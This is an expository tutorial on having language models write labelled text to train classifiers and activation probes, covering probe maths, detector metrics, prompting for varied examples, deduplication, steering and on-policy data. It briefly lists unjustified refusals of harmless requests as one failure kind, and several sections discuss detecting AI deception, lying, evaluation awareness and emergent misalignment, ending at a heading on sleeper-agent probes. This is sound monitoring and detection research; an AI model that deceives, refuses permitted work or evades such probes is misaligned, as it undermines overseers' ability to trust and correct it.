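# Using language models to write labelled text for training classifiers and probing model internals

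## Probes, classifiers and why language models write their training text

A probe is a small classifier that takes in the internal numbers of a language model and estimates whether some property is present, for instance whether a user's request is malicious or whether a statement is true. A researcher needs a few dozen to several thousand labelled texts to train one. For many properties nobody has such texts, so researchers usually have a language model write them. The *generator* is the model that writes the text, the *studied model* is the model whose internal numbers the probe takes in, and a *judge* is a model that assigns or checks labels. One model can fill more than one of these roles.

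### Activations, probes and concept directions

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers for every token. These lists are the model's activations. Each list usually has thousands of entries and can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Researchers rarely keep all the activations. For example, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, used only those from layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B.

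The most common probe is linear:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation of one token, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1, so p can serve as a probability. Training adjusts w and b until p is high for positive examples and low for negative ones, but doesn't change the studied model. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared such probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, because they measure the network without affecting it.

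A conversation has many tokens but needs one score, so a probe also needs a rule for combining information across tokens. The simplest rule averages over all tokens, but it can fail badly. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyber attacks, and their averaging linear probe missed 99% of the attacks hidden in very long prompts. Other rules use the highest token score or a weighted average with learned weights.

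There is also a way to get w with no training at all. Average the activations of the positive texts, average those of the negative texts, and subtract:

w = mean(positive) − mean(negative)

The result is a *concept direction*, a direction in activation space associated with the property. Suppose each activation had only two numbers. Two positive texts give (3, 1) and (5, 3), with mean (4, 2). Two negative texts give (1, 2) and (1, 0), with mean (1, 1). The difference between the means is w = (3, 1). At their midpoint, (2.5, 1.5), w·h is 9, so setting b = −9 puts the boundary there. A new text at (3, 2) gets 9 + 2 − 9 = 2, and sigmoid(2) is about 0.88, so the text is probably positive. A text at (2, 1) gets −2, and sigmoid(−2) is about 0.12.

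The composition of the training text matters so much here because that subtraction includes every average difference between the two sets of texts. If the positive texts were also longer, and length affected the second number, then the 1 in (3, 1) would partly measure length.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, explained when the difference of means works better than logistic regression, the standard way of training w. Suppose the model represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another, and the two are not at right angles. Logistic regression tilts w to cancel interference from the unrelated feature, which can help it classify the training examples but moves w off the truth direction. The difference of means stays on the truth direction as long as the unrelated feature is equally common among true and false statements. In their experiments the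 two methods classified about equally well, but altering the model's activations along the difference of means had more effect on whether the model treated a statement as true than altering them along the logistic regression direction.

### Probes compared with classifiers that read the text

A classifier, as the term is used here, works from the text. *Constitutional Classifiers*, for example, describes language models fine-tuned on generated queries and replies to recognise harmful content. A language model given a written instruction can also classify text without any training for the task. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) describes a trade-off between prompting and probing. Prompting a model needs no labelled examples but requires extra computation for every text. A probe adds almost no computation because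 it reuses activations that the studied model has already computed, but it may need a lot of labelled data for training. Kramár and colleagues report that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model monitor.

Text classifiers and probes can be compared as detectors on accuracy and price, but they provide different evidence about the studied model. An accurate text classifier shows that the label is predictable from the words, while an accurate probe shows that a simple formula can recover the label from the activations at one layer. Alain and Bengio pointed out that no layer can add information that the input lacked, but layers can change how easily a linear classifier extracts the information that is there. In ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, the error of their probes fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block of layers.

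A probe can find information that the model does not *use*. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews experiments in which probes recovered a property that was of no use for the task the model had learned. Even an untrained network can support a decent probe. When Alain and Bengio attached probes to a digit-recognition network with random weights, the probes' error dropped from 8% to 2% across its layers. A probe's score therefore needs a comparison. One control that Belinkov describes is to shuffle the labels at random and train the probe again. If the probe still does well, it has memorised its examples, and the original score is weak evidence about the model.

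### Measuring a detector

Take six texts that a probe has scored:

| Text | True label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | positive | 0.95 |
| B | negative | 0.85 |
| C | positive | 0.80 |
| D | positive | 0.60 |
| E | negative | 0.30 |
| F | negative | 0.10 |

AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Three positives and three negatives make nine pairs. The positive scores higher in seven of them, and the other two are the pairs where the negative B outscores the positives C and D. The AUROC is therefore 7/9, or 0.78. Guessing would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

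AUROC can be calculated without choosing a threshold, but a working detector needs one to determine when to raise an alarm. The true-positive rate is the share of positives above the threshold, and the false-positive rate is the share of negatives above it. If the researcher tolerates no false alarms in the table, the threshold must be above 0.85 and the detector finds only A, a true-positive rate of one in three. If one negative in three may pass, the threshold can drop to 0.60 and the detector finds every positive. The single high-scoring negative therefore puts two of the nine pairs in the wrong order for AUROC, and makes the detector miss two of the three positives when no false alarms are allowed. McKenzie and colleagues reported an average AUROC above 0.95 on their development data for a type of probe that, on test data, found only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a false-positive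 rate of 1%.

Strict thresholds matter because the things people want to detect are rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. That is about 100 in every million messages. A detector with a false-positive rate of 1% would also wrongly flag roughly 10,000 others, so even if it found all 100, about 99% of its alarms would be false.

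### Why real examples are scarce

Such rare examples are hard to collect. At one message in 10,000, a researcher who wanted 1,000 positives would have to go through about ten million randomly drawn messages. Few people could try, because the logs belong to the companies that run the models and contain private matters. Kramár and colleagues could train partly on Google's user traffic, stripped of personal information, but security experts still gathered and labelled their real attack prompts by hand. Nadăs, Diosan and Tomescu (2025), in *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models*, list cost, privacy and control among the reasons for generating text. Control here means that a researcher can request more examples of an unusual case, rather than being limited to what people happened to write.

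Some properties are hard to label as well as rare. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the field lacks examples of strategic deception that anyone can label with confidence. They define strategic deception as trying to cause a false belief in order to bring something about, so the label depends on the model's beliefs and aims, which the transcript alone may not reveal. For example, a model fine-tuned to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice produces falsehoods, but probably as a trained reflex rather than an attempt to make Alice believe them. A model told to play a liar raises a similar doubt. Generating more scenes in which an assistant lies would not remove this difficulty, because a written scene of lying is not an instance of the studied model deceiving anyone.

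### What the model does, and what the text is for

People use "synthetic data" to describe the results of three different tasks. A model may write new text to fit a label chosen in advance, label existing text, or rewrite existing text, either to change its label or to change its form while keeping the label.

Writing new text, labelling existing text and rewriting text can each go wrong in different ways. New text may not fit the label it was written for, or may fit it too obviously. McKenzie and colleagues found that when they simply asked GPT-4o for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, it relied on particular words to convey the difference. A model that labels text can make mistakes even when the text is genuine. Tillman and Mossing used one of the safest forms of labelling: the studied model answered factual questions, and a second model marked the answers using an answer key. Rewriting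 can change more than intended. Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro recast attack requests as stories. Because this might turn a malicious request into a harmless one, they used a judge to check that the reply to each story was still harmful.

The uses of the generated text differ in what text they need. One use is to train a detector, which should do well on whatever real users write. Another is to locate a concept inside the studied model. According to *On the data requirements of probing* (2022), an ordinary classifier aims for high performance on real-world data, while a probe used for analysis measures how easily a property can be decoded, and its data should work like a set of test cases that includes awkward ones. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) used probes for this second purpose. It built them by subtracting average activations in "deployment"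 contexts from those in "testing" contexts, and compared them with classifiers that used only prompt length or special tokens. Other researchers have used a similar method to find directions for emotions from stories that a generator wrote.

The third use is testing. Generated text is good at exposing failures because a researcher can request exactly the cases that seem risky. Success on generated text is weaker evidence that a classifier or probe will work on real text, because training and test text from similar generators may share patterns that real users' writing lacks.

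### From template sentences to generated conversations

Belinkov traces probing of language representations to two studies from 2015, which predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. To study truth, researchers later assembled large sets of short statements. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) fed true and false statements to two models of about seven billion parameters and trained a small neural network on the activations. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they trained on five topics and tested on a sixth. Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that these probes failed on statements containing the word "not". Marks and Tegmark responded with template sentences, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", and negated copies of them. The correlation between truth and the probability the model assigned to the text was 0.85 for the plain sentences and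 −0.63 for the negated ones, so poor results on the negated sentences would reveal a probe that had learned only plausibility.

Meanwhile, other researchers had begun generating training text for ordinary classifiers. *ZeroGen* (Ye, Gao and colleagues, 2022) draws a label at random, puts it into a prompt such as "The movie review in positive sentiment is:", and has a language model finish the sentence. A small classifier trained on 200,000 such examples from GPT-2 XL reached 84.3% accuracy on real film reviews, against 87.2% for the same classifier trained on 25,000 human-labelled reviews. The gap was much larger for question answering, with 25.5% exact matches against 76.3%. Language models have since become good enough to write whole conversations, and probe researchers have adopted the method. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty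 (2026) calls the training data for monitoring probes "almost always synthetic". The basic prompt in that paper contains a task statement, a paragraph defining the class, one pair of contrasting examples, and a request for a batch of new two-turn conversations. It is repeated until each class has 300 conversations.

### Training on one kind of text and using the result on another

A detector trained on generated text learns from one distribution, meaning one mixture of topics, lengths, styles and situations, and may not work on the different distribution where it is used. Testing it on held-out generated text does not settle this, because a high score there shows only that the detector can separate the generator's positives from the generator's negatives.

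The drop can be drastic. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that a probe on the model Gemma-3-4b-it scored 98.8% on the dataset its training examples came from, but 7.5% and 11.9% on HarmBench and AdvBench, two other collections of harmful requests. Kramár and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by changing the training data while keeping the probe's design the same. The probe missed 88% of attacks in very long prompts when it was trained only on short prompts, and 1.3% when the training set also included long ones. The two versions missed similar shares of short attacks (10.0% and 9.4%), so a test on short prompts would not have revealed the problem. Adding long prompts made training 22 times as expensive.

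A concept direction may not be intended for use on real traffic, but researchers still need to know whether it represents the concept or something that merely accompanied it in the training text. Marks and Tegmark built a dataset to test this, using text that states no facts and ends in either a likely or an unlikely word. A direction learned from this dataset shows how much of the apparent "truth" signal could be explained by how probable the wording is.

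## Defining the label and prompting for varied text

Generating labelled text starts with a written definition of the label. The generator, the judge and anyone who labels a sample by hand all work from it, and where it is vague they may label the same text differently.

### Writing the definition

A definition should settle what counts as positive, which part of the text the label belongs to, where borderline cases fall and which situations the concept covers. Take "the reply does not follow the user's instruction". Checkervarty trained monitoring probes for this concept, although in that paper the positive class is the replies that *do* follow. A definition could read:

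> Judge only the assistant's last reply. It is positive if it fails to do what the user's latest message asks, and negative otherwise. Ignore the topic, the tone and whether the request was sensible. A half-finished task is positive. A refusal is positive if the request was harmless; leave out harmful requests. A clarifying question is negative if the assistant needed the answer to do the task.

Another researcher could reasonably decide some of these points differently. For example, someone who only wants to catch replies that ignore the user altogether would label a reply that leaves the task half-finished as negative.

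A label can apply to a token, a reply or a whole conversation. RAGTruth, a dataset of answers based on supplied documents, marks the individual passages that the documents do not support. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues, 2026) converts these marks into reply labels by counting a reply as positive if it has at least one unsupported passage. Reply labels cannot be converted back into passage marks, because they do not show which words are unsupported. In Checkervarty's work, "harmful" applies to the reply, while "high-stakes" applies to the whole situation. For example, a tool call that issues a tornado warning is high-stakes, but one that looks up last year's energy use is not.

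Mistakes about what the label describes limit how well a detector can score. For one of the test sets of harmful replies, Checkervarty had Claude Opus 5 write five generation prompts, but no probe trained on the resulting text kept improving with more examples. Claude Opus 5 then audited the test labels and rejected about a sixth, mostly because they described the user's request instead of the reply.

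Researchers often leave out borderline cases. The high-stakes test sets use ratings from GPT-4o, counting scores of 8 or more as positive and 3 or less as negative, and omit everything in between. *PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which generates training text for hate-speech detectors, similarly removed the test examples that human annotators had called "offensive". This gives cleaner labels, but real traffic includes borderline cases, so the detector will probably perform worse in use than on the test.

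### Listing the kinds

A *kind* is one type of situation or conversation that the concept covers. Checkervarty lists six kinds for instruction following:

| Kind | What the user asks for | How the reply fails |
|---|---|---|
| Unjustified refusal | Something harmless, such as how to descale a kettle | Declines for no good reason |
| Biased substitution | Which of two people in a short text did something | Names the person a stereotype suggests, against the text |
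| Drift between documents | An answer from a second document, after a question about a first | Answers from the first document again |
| Contradicting the source | An answer based on a supplied passage | States the opposite of the passage |
| Embellishment | A plain answer about a text | Claims more than the text supports |
| Drift in conversation | An answer to a new question | Repeats the answer to the earlier question |

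Writing the list shows what the prompt leaves out. Both forms of drift need at least two questions from the user, but Checkervarty's general prompt asked for conversations of only two messages, so it could not have produced them. The detailed prompt, which described the six kinds, also allowed longer conversations. (A later section covers how much the detail in a prompt changes probe scores.) The list itself has no kind for a user who asks for three bullet points and gets five, so a researcher who cares about format would have to add one.

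Checkervarty's detailed prompt assigned each request to one kind, in rotation. But when a language model later sorted the generated conversations, the embellishment kind had too few examples of one class to train a probe on that kind alone. Researchers should therefore count the examples of each kind in the finished text.

### Plain prompts and why they repeat

The simplest method requests one class at a time:

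> [Definition.] Write 10 new conversations in which the assistant's reply does not follow the user's instruction.

A second prompt requests replies that do follow. Adding an example makes the request clearer:

> In one such conversation, the user wants a vegetarian dinner and the assistant suggests roast chicken. Write 10 more, each with a different request.

Chung, Kamar and Amershi (2023), in *Increasing Diversity While Maintaining Accuracy*, found that starting generation with examples made the text fit its labels better and improved the classifiers trained on it. But a generator may copy an example it is given. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 repeated one example sentence from its prompt in more than 25 of 60 generated interviews, despite instructions to vary them. Rotating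 the examples reduces this risk. Chung and colleagues drew new examples at random for each prompt from a pool that grew to include the generated texts.

Even without an example to copy, a generator repeats itself. When the same prompt is sent in separate requests, each response is generated independently of the others. If each conversation has a 25% chance of opening with a request to summarise an article, 300 requests will produce about 75 that do. Asking for ten texts in one request reduces repetition within that batch, because the earlier texts are in the generator's context. To discourage repetition across batches, Checkervarty listed 25 used openings in the prompt and asked the generator to avoid them.

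Training makes the problem worse. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) reports that *mode collapse*, the overuse of a small set of outputs, was first observed in language models when developers began training them on example replies and human preferences. According to a summary in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), an experiment by Liu found that fine-tuning on example replies preserved variety, while training the model towards preferred replies reduced it. After the preference training, all of a model's sampled answers had essentially the same meaning for 40% to 79% of the questions in a standard test of truthfulness. One proposed cause is typicality bias, which means that people who rate replies tend to prefer familiar-sounding text, so the model learns to produce it.

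Models can still produce less common outputs. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) analyses 1.1 million poems from 16 models and finds that the models overused certain words, openings and rhymes but also produced a long tail of rarer ones. Switching to a different generator may add less variety than hoped, because models share some habits. In *CreativityNeuro* (2026), researchers asked six models from three families for unrelated words, and "galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the 30 most frequent answers in every family.

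### Attributes, personas and grids

Changing the prompt between requests moves the generator to different parts of its range. One way is to specify attributes:

> Write one conversation in which the reply does not follow the instruction. Topic: home repairs. User's message: under eight words. Tone: impatient. Language: Spanish.

*Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator* (Yu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) calls this method AttrPrompt. ChatGPT proposed attributes and values, the researchers chose among them, and a program drew a random combination for each request. For news articles, the attributes were subtopic, location, style and length. With a plain prompt, about 68% of the articles were set in North America and 0.7% in Africa. On four tasks with 23 to 50 topics each, training on AttrPrompt text instead of plainly prompted text made classifiers about 6 to 10 percentage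 points more accurate. AttrPrompt matched the plain prompt's performance at 5% of its generation cost. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely, did not significantly improve the plain prompt's results.

Some attribute values change the label. Yu and colleagues give the example of an "economy" article about how trade tariffs affect manufacturers, which could equally belong under "international business". They had ChatGPT find and remove such values. On product reviews, classifiers trained without this filter were 4.4 points less accurate. Drawing the attributes differently for each class can also cause problems. If only the failing conversations had impatient users, impatience would become a *shortcut*, a feature that correlates with the label in the training text but is not the intended concept.

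Researchers also need to choose values that real users would produce. In *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?*, Ventirozos, Armitage and colleagues (2026) generated search queries for a British used-car website. Their queries averaged 17.6 words, whereas the median query on the live site had three. Nearly half of the real queries had one or two words, compared with 0.9% of the generated ones.

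A persona is a description of a person, and it sets many attributes at once:

> The user is a retired bus driver who distrusts computers and types with one finger. Write this person's request and a reply that does not follow it.

Zhang and colleagues collected 457,000 personas, some from a general collection and some that GPT-4o inferred from hateful posts on the forum 4chan. They chose 2,285 of these by farthest point sampling, which starts from a random persona and repeatedly adds the one least similar to any already chosen. Random sampling would have produced many near-copies of common types, such as political commentators. *Persona Generators* (2026) describes a similar aim of covering the range of possible traits and opinions instead of imitating specific individuals.

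It is less clear that detailed personas are worth their length. Ventirozos and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kambhatla and colleagues in which adding fine-grained persona details made the wording little more varied than other prompts of the same length did. A fair test of personas therefore needs a comparison prompt of equal length.

A grid requests every combination of topic and label, often with the kind as a third dimension:

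> Topic: tax returns. Kind: contradicting the source. Label: does not follow. Write three conversations.

With 40 topics, six kinds and two labels, a program would send 480 such prompts and receive 1,440 conversations. Every topic would be equally common in both classes. Marks and Tegmark gave this as the condition for the difference of means to point in the concept's own direction. A later section describes a similar grid of stories that researchers use to look for emotion directions.

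A balanced grid of prompts may still produce unbalanced texts. Zhang and colleagues combined 2,285 personas with 34 identity groups and either positive or negative views, which gave 155,380 prompts for each of eight generators. Claude 3 Haiku produced usable text for 12.3% of them and Llama 3.1 8B for 99.2%. Half of the prompts asked for negative views, but only 13.9% of the texts were labelled hate speech, which required votes from at least four of six judges. The researchers then balanced the texts by taking equal numbers of hateful and non-hateful ones for each group.

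### Making the classes differ only in the label

Topics can match across the classes while the individual conversations still differ in many ways. A *contrast pair* is two texts alike in everything except the property being labelled. For instruction following, the two texts can share the user's turn:

> Write one user request. Then write two replies of similar length and tone, one that does what the user asked and one that does not.

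Checkervarty's test sets for instruction following all consist of such pairs. Each request appears once in each class, so a probe that had learned only to recognise topics would score no better than chance. Pairs also suit the difference of means. Most language models process text from left to right, so the activations for the user's tokens are identical in both members of a pair and cancel in the subtraction. The remaining difference comes from the replies, including their length and style. For this reason, the prompt above specifies similar length and tone, and a stock refusal is a poor match for a full answer.

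A positive and a negative example can share the same user message only if the label describes the reply. "High-stakes" describes the situation, so the generator has to change the user's message, but as little as possible, for instance by changing a question about a houseplant's medicine to one about a child's.

A ban on naming the concept deals with a different problem, which is that generators tend to announce the label:

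> Do not use the words "instruction", "ignore" or "refuse". Nobody in the conversation may comment on the mistake.

Without the ban, the failing assistant might write that it knows the user wanted a list but will provide an essay. A probe could then learn to detect this admission instead of the failure itself. McKenzie and colleagues had a similar problem when GPT-4o used particular words to mark high-stakes messages. The generator may switch to synonyms that aren't on the banned list, so a ban works best together with pairs.

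It is uncertain how much removing telltale words improves a probe. Checkervarty deleted the examples that a simple word-counting classifier could most easily sort into classes. Across 43 sets of text written to fool a probe, this changed AUROC by an average of −0.0001. This is evidence against the filter for this type of text, but Checkervarty did not test banning telltale words in the prompt.

### Measuring variety and removing near-duplicates

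The simplest measures of variety compare words. Vocabulary size is the number of different words in the whole set. In Yu and colleagues' news data, it was 20,600 for the plain prompt, 21,400 for AttrPrompt and 70,800 for real articles, so attributes closed very little of the gap. Distinct-2 is the number of different adjacent word pairs divided by the total number of pairs. Researchers also compress the whole set as a file, because repetitive text shrinks more.

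Measures based on words miss ideas that are repeated in different wording. An embedding model converts a text to a single list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles, and subtracting it from 1 gives a distance. Zhang and colleagues found that personas raised the average distance between GPT-4o-mini's texts from 0.42 to 0.58. Personas that were further apart also tended to produce texts that were further apart, with a correlation of 0.61.

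These averages should be calculated within each class. In the news data, AttrPrompt's articles were more varied within a class than the plain prompt's, with an average similarity of 0.47 against 0.57. Across the whole set they looked less varied, with an average of 0.18 against 0.14, because articles from different classes were more alike. This isn't a problem in training text if the articles still fit their labels.

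Removing near-duplicates requires a similarity score for individual pairs of texts. The Jaccard similarity of two sets is the number of items they share divided by the number of items that appear in either. Take two generated requests:

- "Summarise this article in three short bullet points"
- "Summarise this report in three short bullet points"

Each has seven adjacent word pairs, from "summarise this" to "bullet points". They share five, which leaves 7 + 7 − 5 = 9 different pairs, so the Jaccard similarity is 5/9, or 0.56. With single words it would be 7/9, or 0.78. A threshold for deleting duplicates therefore means little unless the researcher also reports the unit of comparison.

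Comparing every text with every other becomes slow, since 10,000 texts make about 50 million pairs. MinHash speeds this up by estimating the similarity. A hash function assigns a fixed, random-looking number to each word pair, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each text. In the example, each of the nine word pairs is equally likely to have the smallest number, and the two texts have the same minimum exactly when that word pair is one of the five they share. The chance of a match is therefore 5/9, the Jaccard similarity. With 100 hash functions, about 56 of the minimums should match.

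The program can then find likely duplicates without comparing every pair of texts. It divides each text's 100 numbers into 20 groups of five and compares two texts only if at least one whole group matches. Two texts with similarity J have a 1 − (1 − J⁵)²⁰ chance of being compared. That chance is over 99.9% when J is 0.8, about 66% for the two requests above and under 1% when J is 0.2.

MinHash does not detect paraphrases, so researchers may add a filter based on embeddings. Zhang and colleagues dropped any of their 305,616 personas from 4chan that had a cosine similarity of 0.9 or more to one they had already kept, which removed about 16%. The two members of a contrast pair are near-duplicates by design, so a filter that compares individual texts can delete one and break the pair. It should compare whole pairs instead, and keep or delete both members together.

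### Variety and label accuracy

Variety is useful only if the texts still fit their labels, since random words would score highly on most measures of variety. Chung and colleagues examined this trade-off between variety and label accuracy in 2023, using GPT-3 and eight classification tasks. Raising the temperature and suppressing tokens that had already appeared often both made the texts more varied and the labels less accurate, and suppression reduced label accuracy more. Either method alone improved the classifiers trained on the text, but using both improved them little more than a high temperature alone.

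But when the researchers used both methods and then corrected every wrong label, classifier accuracy rose by 14.4 percentage points. Correcting 180 labels and training simple models to extend the corrections to the remaining texts produced classifiers that were more accurate than GPT-3 when it classified texts itself from a few examples. Removing texts that fitted none of the labels did not consistently help. The paper presents the corrections as human work, but in the experiment a strong classifier, usually one trained on real labelled data, made them. A researcher with a new concept would not have such a classifier, and human annotators might do worse.

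The trade-off persists with newer generators. Ventirozos and colleagues used six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to turn structured car searches into 118,098 natural-language queries. They then trained a small model on the queries from each type of prompt and tested how well it recovered the search fields from queries written by people. They measured this with F1, which combines the share of predicted fields that are right with the share of true fields found. All eight enriched prompts beat the plain one, which scored 76.0, but more varied wording did not reliably bring larger gains. Varying the grammar, for example by asking for fragments or commands, made the wording much more varied but raised the score only to 76.9. The score rose to 79.4 when prompts combined personality traits with vague adjectives such as "reliable", although this barely changed the variety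 of wording.

Prompts that varied the grammar also produced more queries that didn't match their labels. Three judges examined 927 generated queries that every trained model had got wrong, and attributed 37% of these failures to the generator. The share was 28% for the prompt with personality traits alone and 38% to 42% for the four prompts that varied the grammar. The generator's most common error was leaving out a requirement, such as the word "under" in a price limit. The judges saw only queries that every model had missed, so these figures can help compare prompts but do not give the error rate of the whole dataset.

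The same could happen with instruction following. If a prompt asks for a terse user and the generator leaves "in three bullet points" out of the request, there is no format instruction for the reply to violate, so the conversation may be labelled as a failure without containing one.

### Steering the generator

All the methods so far change the prompt. *Activation steering* changes the generator's activations while it writes. The researcher calculates a concept direction v and adds a multiple of it for each new token:

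h ← h + λv

Here h is the generator's activation and λ sets the strength. The method is attractive for behaviour that safety training has made rare, such as toxic or sycophantic replies, because it does not depend on finding a prompt that elicits them.

Deshpande and colleagues tested steering as a source of training text for four concepts: toxicity, sycophancy, hallucination and unfaithfulness to a supplied document. They used four methods to calculate steering directions from 128 pairs of examples per concept, then steered OLMo-2 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Stronger steering made the text fit the concept better, according to a judge, but made it less coherent. Variety across the set of texts, measured by compression, fell for every combination of model and concept except sycophancy on the smaller model. Variety within each text fell less, so someone reading a few samples could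 easily miss the loss of variety across the set.

The researchers then replaced the positive examples in real training sets with steered text from the smaller model, trained text classifiers on these sets and tested them on real examples. Steering beat prompting in only 41 of 136 settings. The main experiment steered every layer, and steering did better in 29 of 112 settings, 19 of them for unfaithfulness and none for toxicity. A follow-up steered one layer at a time, for unfaithfulness only, and steering did better in 12 of 24 settings. The best steered setting beat prompting for three of the four concepts, but this compares the best of 28 steered runs with a single prompted run, which favours steering even if the differences are partly luck.

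Choosing the setting whose text best fits the concept would be a mistake, because for sycophancy and unfaithfulness a better fit went with worse classifiers (correlations of −0.41 and −0.57). Deshpande and colleagues recommend choosing the strength by the harmonic mean of concept fit, coherence and variety, which is low if any of the three is low. Its correlation with classifier performance was positive for every concept but never above 0.49 in the main experiment, so it can narrow the search, but the classifiers still need to be tested on real text.

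Steering can also increase variety. In *Want Better Synthetic Data?*, Cegin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) generated sentiment and topic examples in 11 languages. They steered towards the target language, or towards "quality", a direction they calculated by subtracting the activations of machine-translated text from those of human-written text. When the prompt contained no examples, steering increased variety in most settings, although the larger Gemma model showed little change. When the prompt contained examples, variety increased less and sometimes fell. *CreativityNeuro* also reports that activation steering made answers less alike on idea-generation tasks.

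The choice of direction probably explains much of the difference. Deshpande and colleagues steered towards the label itself, which pushes every positive example the same way, whereas Cegin and colleagues left the label to the prompt and steered towards a property that both classes should have. Steering both classes equally also prevents a classifier from using the side effects of steering to tell them apart. Deshpande and colleagues steered only the positives in their training sets, and reply length changed with steering strength, so a classifier could have used length as a shortcut.

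If the model being studied also generates the text, its activations during steering contain the added vector λv, and a probe trained on them could simply detect that vector. The researcher should therefore save the text, run it through the model again without steering, and train the probe on the new activations.

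## Producing examples of what the model itself does

Some labels, such as whether a message mentions a medical emergency, apply to a text regardless of who wrote it. A generator can write examples for these labels, and the studied model only has to read them. Other labels, such as lying, describe what a model is doing when it produces the text. If another model wrote the lie, the studied model may read it without being in the state that the probe should detect.

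Text that the studied model wrote is *on-policy*, and text from any other writer is *off-policy*. On-policy text is closer to the text a probe will be used on, but knowing that the model wrote it isn't enough to label it. For example, a model can write a falsehood because it is mistaken, because an instruction requires it, or because it is playing a role.

### A false sentence in three situations

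Suppose a studied model knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia. It could still encounter or produce the sentence "Sydney is the capital of Australia":

- It reads the sentence in a user's message.
- A system prompt (the instructions that open a conversation) tells it to answer geography questions wrongly, and it writes the sentence.
- A system prompt makes it a spokesperson for Sydney's tourist board, without telling it to lie, and it writes the sentence anyway.

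The model chooses the falsehood only in the spokesperson case, in the limited sense that nobody told it to say something false. A probe that scores the sentence highly in all three situations probably detects falsehood rather than lying. The researcher also needs a true sentence in each situation to interpret the scores. If "Canberra is the capital of Australia" scores highly under the instruction to answer wrongly, the probe is responding to the instruction.

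In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures. The user's messages contained false statements that the figure would have believed. A truth probe then scored the statements on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one. Fine-tuning the model to speak in character raised the scores by only 0.05, although the model claimed the character's identity in 98% of its answers. Emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful examples makes a model behave badly in general, raised the scores of falsehoods about historical atrocities and their perpetrators by 0.28. If training changes what a model represents as true, it may be wrong to call its false statements lies.

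von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, object that statements in a user's message leave it unclear whether the model would say them itself. Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they put the statements in the model's own turn, but the model had not chosen those words either.

To label the spokesperson's answer a lie, a researcher must also show that it contradicts what the model represents as true. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, asked each question neutrally and then under pressure, and treated a contradiction as a possible lie. A GPT-5 judge then reviewed the cases using the correct answers and changed about a quarter of the labels. Comparing the two answers assumes that the model represents the facts the same way in both conversations. But *Linear representations in language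 models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that a model's representation of a statement can switch from factual to non-factual during a conversation.

### Ways to get labelled examples

The main methods differ in who writes the reply and in what separates the two classes:

| Method | Positive example | Negative example | Who writes the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling and sorting | A reply that shows the behaviour | Another reply to the same request that doesn't | Studied model |
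| Prefilled reply | A reply with the behaviour, placed in the model's turn | A reply without it, placed there too | Another writer |
| Yes/no pair | "Yes" to a question about doing something dangerous | "No" to the same question | Researcher |
| Instructed facts | A fact after an instruction to deceive | The same fact after an instruction to be honest | Researcher or existing dataset |
| Opposed system prompts | A reply under a prompt that encourages a trait | A reply under a prompt that discourages it | Studied model |
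| Trained model | A false denial of a trained behaviour | An honest answer about something else | Studied model after fine-tuning |

The most direct method is to sample replies and sort them. For instruction following, the researcher could send each request 20 times, have a judge label the replies, and keep only the requests that produced both successes and failures. Both classes would then cover the same requests, and no prompt would tell the model to fail. The failing replies might still be shorter or vaguer than the others. Rarer behaviours also require more replies. If the model fails 2% of the time, collecting 500 failures takes about 25,000 replies.

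Prefilling avoids this problem and gives the researcher full control over wording, so the two replies can match in length and tone. However, the studied model may be very unlikely to write either reply on its own. If the dishonest replies are also less likely than the honest ones, a probe may learn to detect unlikely text instead of dishonesty.

There is some evidence that on-policy text is worth the trouble. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. Replacing web text with reasoning written by the studied model raised the benchmark score, adjusted for guessing, from 0.244 to 0.274. The paper's proposed explanation is that predicting the next words of a web page mostly requires knowing the earlier words, and says little about what the model represents. The replacement changed the type of text as well as its writer,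 so the gain may not come entirely from the text being on-policy. (A later section covers adding samples from real deployments.)

### Yes/no pairs and the sleeper-agent probes

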